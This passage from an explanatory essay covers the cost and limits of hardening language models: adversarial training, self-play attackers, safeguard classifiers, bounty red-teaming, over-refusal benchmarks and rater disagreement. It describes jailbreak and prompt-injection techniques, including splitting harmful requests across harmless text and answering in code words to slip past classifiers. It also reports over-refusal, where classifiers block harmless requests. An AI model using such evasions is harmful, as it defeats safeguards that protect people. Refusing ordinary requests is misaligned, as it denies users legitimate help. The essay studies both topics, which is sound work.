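Adding token search to a tenth of the training examples halved the share of requests on which attacks succeeded, from 15% to 7.5%. It also raised the cost about sevenfold, even though these searches ran for 100 steps instead of the usual 500. Attacks succeeded on three fewer of the 40 requests, but the model became more likely to refuse harmless ones. Whether this tradeoff is worth $70 depends on what those three requests were.

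The researchers also tested a shortcut that needs less computing: generating every attack in advance against the original model. With this shortcut, attacks on Zephyr-7B succeeded for 25% of requests instead of 12.5%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share was 52.5% instead of 25%. This is good evidence that finding new attacks as the model changes, the computationally demanding part of adversarial training, helps the model resist attacks.

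*MixAT* also tested larger models, up to a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and again found greater robustness but a loss of usefulness. Training the 32-billion-parameter model cost $53. Afterward, 7.5% of harmful requests got through with at least one of the attacks, compared with 82.5% after CAT. But the model's conversation score fell from 85 to 70, and it answered fewer than half of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal.

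These results come from small samples, and outside measurements of the same model can differ widely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an automated rephrasing attack succeeded against the released R2D2 model 60% of the time, while *MixAT* reports a 7.5% success rate for an attack of the same name.

The prices also cover only successful final runs. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments, roughly 140 times the 13 or so GPU-hours that *MixAT* estimates for one CAT run on a 7-billion-parameter model. Much of the total presumably went to other models and testing, but a developer trying a new method would need similar extra computing.

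### Training the attacker too

In self-play, a language model learns to write attacks in ordinary words while a defender learns to resist them. Writing a 100-token attack and a 300-token answer takes about 400 runs of a model, plus a judge's verdict. That is far less than 256,000 evaluations, but training needs a great many exchanges.

The simplest arrangement uses one model as both attacker and defender. *MAGIC* (2026) describes an earlier method, Self-RedTeam (2025), in which the model rewrites a request as an attack and then answers it. A separate judge labels the results, and training updates the same weights for both roles. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses a single model, with a judge that scores each answer from 1 for a safe response to 5 for a complete failure. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains what the defender loses.

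Sharing one set of weights saves memory, but the same model must then learn both to write attacks and to refuse them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead trains two separate models in a game that need not be zero-sum. The defender can therefore earn rewards for things other than thwarting the attacker, such as giving a helpful answer to a harmless question.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) compared its own two-model method with these approaches, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as the defender. This defender was more robust than Self-RedTeam's. It matched the model from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* on two robustness tests and did worse on two others, but it answered more harmless requests in one over-refusal test. Its scores for knowledge, reasoning and following instructions barely changed. The defender also became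 more robust when its attacker had 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, which suggests that developers can gain some robustness by using more computing power for a bigger attacker.

OpenAI has tried self-play on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that the company built from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, giving a model instructions that conflict with what its developer or user wants, often by hiding them in a web page or email that the model reads. It can try an attack on a defending model, see what happens and revise the attack. It earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defenders earn rewards for resisting and finishing their original task.

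Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A developer who copied this approach would in effect run that stage twice, once for the product and once for its attacker. The same attacker can help train more than one model, which reduces the extra computing per model, but Wallace and colleagues expect to keep training stronger attackers.

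Some of the computation goes toward making the attacks more varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow set of attacks. Training against many defenders led it to search for weaknesses specific to each. Wallace and colleagues also compared self-play with attackers that did not learn, and the defenders trained through self-play improved faster and ended up more robust.

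OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier competition, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure measures resistance to the attacker that helped train the model. In a harder test, with strong attacks, types of task and whole scenarios that the researchers had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks. The researchers had picked difficult cases, so these rates don't predict how often ordinary attacks would work, but they suggest that robustness carries over only partly to new situations, even with a frontier company's budget.

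OpenAI says the training did not affect the model's normal capabilities and that the robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests. If so, self-play avoids much of the loss seen in the smaller studies. But GPT-Red trained less on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, such as help with a weapon, than on prompt injection, so its results are weaker evidence about the harmful requests that R2D2, CAT and *MixAT* are meant to stop.

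### When both sides spend more

A developer with a larger budget could train a bigger model, do more adversarial training, or both. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied how each affects robustness. They used models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly as classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. Classification made the attacks easy to judge, because an attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

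Without safety training, bigger models were not reliably more robust. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, a model more than 50 times the size of another was easier to attack. *HarmBench* likewise found no relation between size and robustness within six families of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

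Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. On the spam task, adversarial training that used only 0.001% of the original training compute cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%.

Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computing in total because each example took more of it to process. If people write and judge the attacks at $3 each, as in the publisher's original budget, needing fewer examples could save money. If a program generates the attacks, computing will probably account for most of the cost.

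Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker must spend when the defender spends more. They held the attack success rate at 2% and compared the computing on each side. The relationship was roughly

Attack compute = c × (defence compute)ˢ

where c is a constant and s is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If s is 1, both sides have to double their spending together. In the main comparison, on spam, s was below 1 for every size of model, which favours the attacker. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much to get back to 2%.

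Larger models shifted the whole line relating attack compute to defence compute in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues, but this extrapolates a long way from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Larger models resisted the attack fairly well when the attacker moved the added text slightly, but no model resisted it reliably when the text moved to the beginning of the prompt.

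Howe and colleagues trained their models with token search, which takes more compute than continuous attacks. They note that continuous attacks might give the defender more robustness for the same compute.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about size, using versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more computing to attack, but their robustness did not necessarily improve to match. Part of the extra computing is needed just to run a bigger model. This may deter an attacker on a small budget, but it also makes every test more expensive for the developer.

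There is still little evidence about the largest models. The open comparisons of adversarial training in these studies stop at 32 billion parameters, and Xhonneux and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to try 70 billion. *MixAT* found that cost rose roughly in line with model size, at about $1.60 per billion parameters. At that rate, training a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $1,600, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to spend as much on GPT-Red as on a major training run. GPT-Red had to find new attacks on agents doing long and varied tasks, while *MixAT* reworded a fixed set of harmful requests. The price per parameter is therefore a poor guide to the cost of making a frontier model robust.

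Developers also need compute to attack their own models when testing them, because an attack that fails with little compute may succeed with more. OpenAI reports that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. At the $1.50 per GPU-hour implied by *MixAT*'s estimates, that search would cost over $1 million.

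## What defences cost in refused requests and running expense

The publisher's chatbot has to distinguish readers who want the murderer's name from readers who want to talk about the butler. A safeguard classifier does this by scoring how harmful each request looks and blocking everything above a threshold, also called a decision boundary. "Who did it?" might score 0.95 and "what does the butler serve at dinner?" 0.40. A disguised attempt to get the name, such as a request for a bedtime story with a similar plot, might score only 0.35. If the publisher lowers the threshold to 0.30 to block the bedtime story, the classifier also blocks the question about dinner.

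Adversarial training moves a similar boundary inside the target model. Attackers disguise harmful requests as stories, translations or homework, so a model that learns to refuse them also tends to refuse some harmless requests of the same kinds. Zephyr-7B, for example, answered far fewer harmless requests after *MixAT* training.

A better classifier would reduce the problem by scoring the bedtime story above the dinner question, so that the publisher could block the story and allow the question. Separating the scores takes more data, more computing or both, whereas lowering the threshold takes neither but blocks more harmless requests.

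### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 9,999 are harmless, and the classifier blocks about 50 of them. In general,

Harmless requests blocked per harmful request received = f × (1 − b) / b

where f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of requests that are harmful. If the classifier also catches 95% of harmful requests, fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct. Catching every harmful request would barely change that, because the 50 false alarms would still be there. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

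Whether 50 blocked requests is too many depends on how much damage the harmful one could do. Many people would accept that number to stop someone from making a nerve agent, but it is too many for keeping a novel's ending secret. Blocking also affects some users more than others. A filter for chemical weapons may block a chemist's requests every day but will rarely affect someone who wants a poem.

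### The older dispute in image recognition

Image recognition researchers argued about whether this kind of trade-off is inevitable. Adversarial training had repeatedly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, as it did for Shafahi and colleagues' network.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), proved that for some tasks no training method can avoid a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Their invented task had one dependable clue, which gave the right answer 95% of the time, and many faint clues that were almost perfect when combined. An ordinary classifier uses the faint clues and is nearly always right, but an attacker can change all of them slightly so that together they indicate the wrong answer. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that relies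 only on the dependable clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real pictures are not like this. In several standard collections, they found that pictures of different classes were more than twice as far apart as the usual attacks could move a picture. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists in principle, and they blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods. This is a good reply to the claim that the loss is inevitable, but it doesn't show how to find such a classifier or what the search would require.

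Text requests are in one respect harder to classify than pictures of cats and dogs, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can type exactly the same question. No classifier given only the words can allow one and block the other, however good its training.

### Measuring over-refusal

The usual test for over-refusal gives a model harmless requests that sound dangerous. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program, and a model that refuses has reacted to the word "kill". XSTest, an early test of this kind, pairs such prompts with similar but unsafe ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything or by answering everything. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists results for 81 models on 450 prompts and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

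A newer measure is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on December 1, 2026, with 56 models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreaks are used. Models receive harmful and harmless requests about the same type of danger. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused, which counts more, and the share of harmless ones answered.

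The weights in a combined score can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 97%. With equal weights, B scores higher, 93.5 to 89.5. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, A scores higher, 92.7 to 92.3. Someone choosing a model for a school chemistry department should look at the two percentages separately.

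The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. These omissions make the verdicts easier to defend, but they exclude many of the requests whose refusal users and developers are most likely to disagree about.

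Comparisons between open and proprietary models also need care, because the company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open ones without safety classifiers. This matches what an attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifier off. But a proprietary model's lead may come from its classifier, and an open model's users may see fewer refusals because no classifier is running.

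### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for both refusals and running expense. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution that lists permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The harmless examples went through similar changes, so the classifiers could not simply learn to block anything that looked like a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that spelling out the permitted categories was essential for limiting over-refusal.

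The system used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. The second classifier could stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic then paid outsiders to try to break a prototype. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively took part. They had two months to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour, which is what its freelancers earned in 2022. Nobody got answers to all ten questions, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

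However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, it would block about 4,400 harmless requests for each harmful one.

The researchers therefore built an improved version, covering only chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A separate announcement, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% and that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The sample was 5,000 conversations, so 0.38 points is about 19 of them.

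Red teamers therefore spent their thousands of hours attacking a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic, but red teamers had never attacked it.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that used classifiers to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Some 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in normal use.

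### Making the classifier cheaper

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor. Testing had exposed two weaknesses in the old design. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through harmless text, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier reading only the answer. The new system replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads both together. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but it took 50% more computing than the old system.

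To save computing, they put a smaller classifier in front. It costs about a third as much to run and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per request, the pair costs

1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on monitoring Google's models, traces this arrangement to a 2001 system for detecting objects in pictures, in which a cheap first layer rejected most negative examples and left the doubtful ones for slower checks. The arrangement also helps with over-refusal. A false alarm from the small classifier costs some computing, but the user gets a refusal only if the larger one agrees. Anthropic compares this to referring a customer to a manager.

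The first check accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. A language model produces long lists of internal numbers as it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. This adds little computation because the model has already produced the numbers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one of Google's open models would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decided those cases.

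| System (Cunningham and colleagues) | Computing, compared with the old design | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, request and answer read separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

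A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the two-stage arrangement. Using a newer model for the large classifier accounted for a threefold reduction by itself.

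The final system appears to be the most robust, but the evidence is thin. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious jailbreak. At the old design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-stage version either, and experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

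How far refusals fell depends on the starting point. The 87% drop Anthropic describes, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares that noisy estimate from 5,000 conversations with a share of individual queries in a month of traffic. The newer paper reports 0.073% for the old design, which makes the drop about 32%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate versions. The averages also hide differences between topics. The probe on its own flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues had likewise seen a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions.

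### Paying once and paying on every request

A developer pays for adversarial training before release, and the hardened model then costs no more to run than the original. A safeguard classifier adds to the bill each time someone uses the model:

Total cost = one-off cost + number of requests × extra cost per request

Suppose the publisher has spent $11,400 on hardening its chatbot, and each reply costs one cent to generate. A classifier that adds 23.7% to that cost adds 0.237 cents per reply, so its running expense passes $11,400 after about 4.8 million requests. A classifier that adds 1% would reach the same total after 114 million requests. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the same percentages come to $237 million and $10 million a year.

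The 1% is Anthropic's estimate for the new system on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small model, because the small model is cheaper to run and the classifier's cost doesn't change.

In practice, both approaches involve upfront and recurring expenses. Developers have to train and red-team a classifier as well as run it, and they have to repeat the hardening for each new model. Both approaches also lead to some wrongly refused requests throughout deployment, which don't appear in training budgets.

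Classifiers add a recurring expense, but they can greatly reduce successful attacks. On a sample of the red teamers' prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that ordinary safety training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. When a new danger appears, a developer can also rewrite the constitution and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

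Some developers reduce running costs by accepting delayed checks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys how companies screen traffic, describes a reasoning model at OpenAI that assesses only what smaller classifiers select. OpenAI sometimes runs this model separately from the conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait, but the verdict may arrive after the answer.

### Whether the costs are temporary

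To test whether false refusals and running expenses will soon disappear as the technology matures, one has to compare defences at the same level of protection, because a developer can eliminate a classifier's false alarms by switching it off. Protection varies a great deal. In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that one attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If Gemini 4 Neon turned out to refuse fewer harmless questions, that might only mean that Google had set a more lenient threshold.

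There is a good case for optimism about computing requirements. The extra computation needed to run Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in a year, and the red-teaming results show no sign that protection got worse.

The case is weaker for refusals, because developers tighten the safeguards as models become more dangerous. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, it happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly on scientific exam questions. A weaker answer is better than none, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries refused a few months earlier, but they make it hard to argue that the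 cost is simply vanishing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the weaker model's answers counted, and dropped significantly when refusals counted as failures.

Anthropic then reduced some of these false alarms with an August update, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing, according to its report *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). For Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses. These classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

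## Why people disagree about what an aligned answer is

Calling a blocked request a false alarm means judging that the request was harmless, and people often disagree about that. They also disagree about answers. Suppose a reader tells the publisher's chatbot that the murder scenes are keeping her awake and asks for the killer's name so that she can stop worrying. The chatbot replies, "Keep an eye on the butler." People who rate this reply might disagree for several different reasons.

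### Four sources of disagreement

Raters can read the same conversation carefully and still disagree, because they may have different aims for the chatbot. Someone who thinks an assistant should obey its user would want it to give the name, and might find the hint too weak. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding harm won't object to giving the name, since a spoiler does little harm to a person who asked for it. A rater who applies the publisher's specification will object, because it forbids revealing the murderer. A rater who thinks the chatbot should serve many people's values will want to hear from the author and other readers first.

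Vague rules cause disagreement even among people who accept the specification. The publisher's rule forbids revealing who did it, but doesn't settle whether a hint counts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that leaves raters unsure whether it covers quotations in a lesson.

Raters also differ in knowledge and background. If the chatbot had said "the man who polishes the silver", a rater who had read the novel would recognise the butler, but one who hadn't might accept the answer. Similarly, a chemist can see that a frightening recipe wouldn't work.

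Finally, people make plain errors. A tired rater presses the wrong button, or misreads the task and rates the question instead of the answer.

Hiring more raters helps with plain error. Suppose each rater gives the right verdict 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that a majority of three is right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90%. With eleven raters it is nearly 99%. But this calculation assumes that a right verdict exists and that the raters don't all make the same mistake. If the instructions confuse everybody in the same way, a thousand raters will be wrong together.

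When people disagree about aims, collecting more labels helps the publisher estimate how many people are on each side, but not decide which side is right. Suppose 60% of people think the chatbot should be allowed to drop hints and 40% think it shouldn't. In about 98% of random samples of 101 raters, the majority would allow hints, so the verdict would look very reliable even though 40% of people object to it.

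### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two raters can agree most of the time simply because failures are rare. Suppose each reads the same 100 transcripts and marks 10 as failures, but only 5 of those are the same. Both pass 85 transcripts, so they agree on 90 of the 100, even though each passed half of the transcripts the other marked as failures.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

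κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If both raters had picked their 10% at random, they would both mark a given transcript as a failure 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so pₑ is 82%. Then

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

The raters achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. When one marks a failure, the other agrees only half the time, which is easy to miss when overall agreement is 90%.

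Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on 1,000 conversations, half with a version of their largest model that had little safety training and half with a version trained to be helpful and harmless. Three reviewers and the attacker each rated how well the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad", on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa, which works for more than two raters, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted a 3 or a 4 as success and anything lower as failure. When they also left out the attackers' ratings, it rose to 0.55, the highest figure they found.

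Part of the disagreement on the full scale was probably over small differences, because the standard version of Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as bad a mismatch as a 0 against a 4. But a maximum of 0.55 on a yes-or-no question is still low, and Ganguli and colleagues described the agreement as "poor to fair". This isn't surprising, since they had chosen not to define "harmful". The disagreement also affects the cost figures for their red team, because the estimate of about $4.40 in wages per successful attack relies on the attackers' own opinion of their success, which reviewers often didn't share.

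### Finding out why raters disagree

A low kappa shows that raters disagree, but not why. Oesterling and colleagues tried to separate the causes, first by asking five language models whether replies about drugs and weapons in a public dataset were safe. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples, even when both came from the same developer. The dataset had no detailed guidelines, so each model applied its own interpretation of "safe".

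Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels in the dataset could change if different people relabelled it. This is a rough guess because it applies a rate from one topic to the whole dataset and a rate from language models to people. They argue the true number is probably higher, since earlier studies found that people disagree about safety more than models do.

They then studied human raters, using an existing dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. For each person, they fitted a short list of rules that predicted the ratings from features of the conversation, such as "the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject". They compared these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Fitting rules this way avoids asking raters to explain themselves, which is slow and often produces explanations made up afterwards. As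 a check, they instructed one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules showed the difference.

Some of the human raters misunderstood the job and marked a conversation as unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the model's reply was fine. Clearer instructions should fix this.

Other disagreements arose because the policy didn't clearly cover some kinds of reply. Some raters objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objections had some merit.

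Groups of raters also differed in their judgments. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Instructions can't resolve that disagreement unless the people writing them decide whether a chatbot has a duty to correct people. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that vague rules and conflicting values are hard to separate, because anyone who clarifies a rule has to choose between values. For example, if the publisher clarifies its rule by adding that hints count as leaks, it overrules everyone who likes hints.

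The usual way to combine labels is a majority vote, which treats a minority's considered view the same as a misread instruction. Oesterling and colleagues suggest preserving minority objections by taking the rules that fit the majority's verdicts and adding the extra rules of under-represented groups. But their rules can only mark a reply as unsafe, so each added group makes the combined policy stricter. The policy could not reflect the view that chatbots already refuse too much, and a model trained on it would probably refuse more harmless requests.

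### Matching raters to the people concerned

A rater's background can matter even when everyone has the same instructions. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) studied this at Google DeepMind with 8,360 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot break a rule of its content policy. Each attacker received a rule to break and, for the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. For attacks on a particular race or gender, the researchers tried to use raters from that group and did so for 62% of the conversations. Raters from outside the group rated the rest, so the researchers could compare the two sets of ratings.

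Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another. The higher figure fits better with its separate results for the hate speech and stereotype rules, since outsiders flagged 41% of conversations under each. Members flagged 50% under the hate speech rule, clearly more than outsiders did, but only 44% under the stereotype rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Background therefore seems to affect judgments about hate speech, though less than the 30% figure suggests.

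In the raters' written reasons, members of a group more often flagged indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often flagged replies that let a user's offensive remark pass without challenge. So the outsiders weren't simply more lenient. Spotting an indirect insult seems to be a matter of knowledge, because people who have heard it before will recognise it. Disagreement over whether a chatbot should challenge its user is closer to a difference in aims, which matching raters to groups can't settle.

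*STAR* also had a procedure for disagreements between raters. Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their scores. If they were two or more points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own score and reasons. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three verdicts instead of replacing them with one. They found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments.

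This costs somewhat more than a simple vote between two people. If a fifth of the conversations went to arbitration, a publisher paying $1 a verdict would spend an average of $2.20 per conversation instead of $2, plus any pay for the time spent writing explanations. In return, it would learn where its rules are unclear. In *STAR*, raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules, and about whether to blame the model when an attacker had tricked it.

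Matching and arbitration produced better-informed verdicts and a record of the arguments, but overall agreement was still modest. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, Weidinger and colleagues found 0.50 for the full scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no verdicts.

### What red teamers think they are looking for

The people who design the tests also disagree about what they are testing for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who had built or reused collections of attack prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous range of possible prompts for any that work, and judged their results by the attack success rate and how much of the range they had covered. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, with the kinds of harm fixed in advance, and wanted to know how often a detector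 matched the existing labels.

Both approaches need somebody to decide what counts as harm, and the practitioners found this difficult. Two couldn't say whether a model that supplies the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song has failed, because they weren't sure about the copyright. A researcher working abroad struggled with prompts about smoking cannabis, since the law was different in his home country. Another pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with harmless fictional ones, which leaves it unclear whether the attack succeeded.

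Practitioners' judgments about harm end up in the datasets that other people use. One practitioner concentrated on illegal activity because he considered it more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from *HarmBench* because their labels didn't match his understanding of the law. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people who reused such datasets seldom questioned these choices, and that practitioners usually assessed risk for a generic population without asking "risk for whom?"

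All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none reported working on red teaming with specialists from outside the field. Fifteen were PhD students, so the study is a better guide to academic research than to company red teams. *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, found that the meaning of red teaming also depends on who employs the tester. Staff at outsourcing firms described red teaming as simulated attacks to find technical risks, while a specialist in risk management described it as testing in advance to stop a model from producing harmful content.

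Official definitions have done little to settle the disagreement. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examines a US executive order, since revoked, that defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The order mentioned red teaming eight times but left open which risks testers should look for, who should take part and how they should report what they find. The paper also compares six real exercises. Some ran for one round and others for several. Some looked for threats to national security and others for anything "harmful". Only half led to published examples of bad behaviour. The paper concludes that red teaming is useful as a broad idea, but that offering it as an answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater".

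Automation has made the term "red teaming" even vaguer. Chouldechova and colleagues note that automated red teaming now overlaps with ordinary safety benchmarks. A company can therefore say it has red-teamed a model whether it ran a fixed list of prompts or paid experts to attack the model for months.

### Better agreement under one policy

Raters agree much more when they all apply the same detailed policy. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) used human labels to test an automated judge. Three people labelled 850 responses to eight kinds of jailbreak and to ordinary instructions, using a safety policy from the industry consortium MLCommons. Their average kappa was 0.786, compared with a maximum of 0.55 in Ganguli and colleagues' study.

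The average kappa slightly overstates agreement because the paper counts two of the nine sets as a perfect 1 when their kappa is undefined. In each of those sets, the raters gave every response the same label, so agreement by chance is 100% and kappa is zero divided by zero. The other seven sets average about 0.72, which is still high, and range from 0.475 to 0.893. In one set, the raters were unanimous on 92% of responses but had a kappa of only 0.527, which happens when nearly all the labels are the same.

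The comparison with earlier work is also loose, because the studies used different raters, transcripts and questions. A proper test would give the same people the same transcripts with and without the policy. Still, it makes sense that people agree more about whether a response breaks a written rule than about whether it is "bad".

Researchers' labels for these figures are a poor guide because they describe similar levels of agreement differently. Suleymanov and colleagues call a kappa of 0.527 "moderate" and Weidinger and colleagues call agreement of about 0.5 "reasonable", while Ganguli and colleagues considered 0.55 no better than fair. Readers can learn more from the number itself and from how common failures were in the sample.

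### Why agreement doesn't make a policy right

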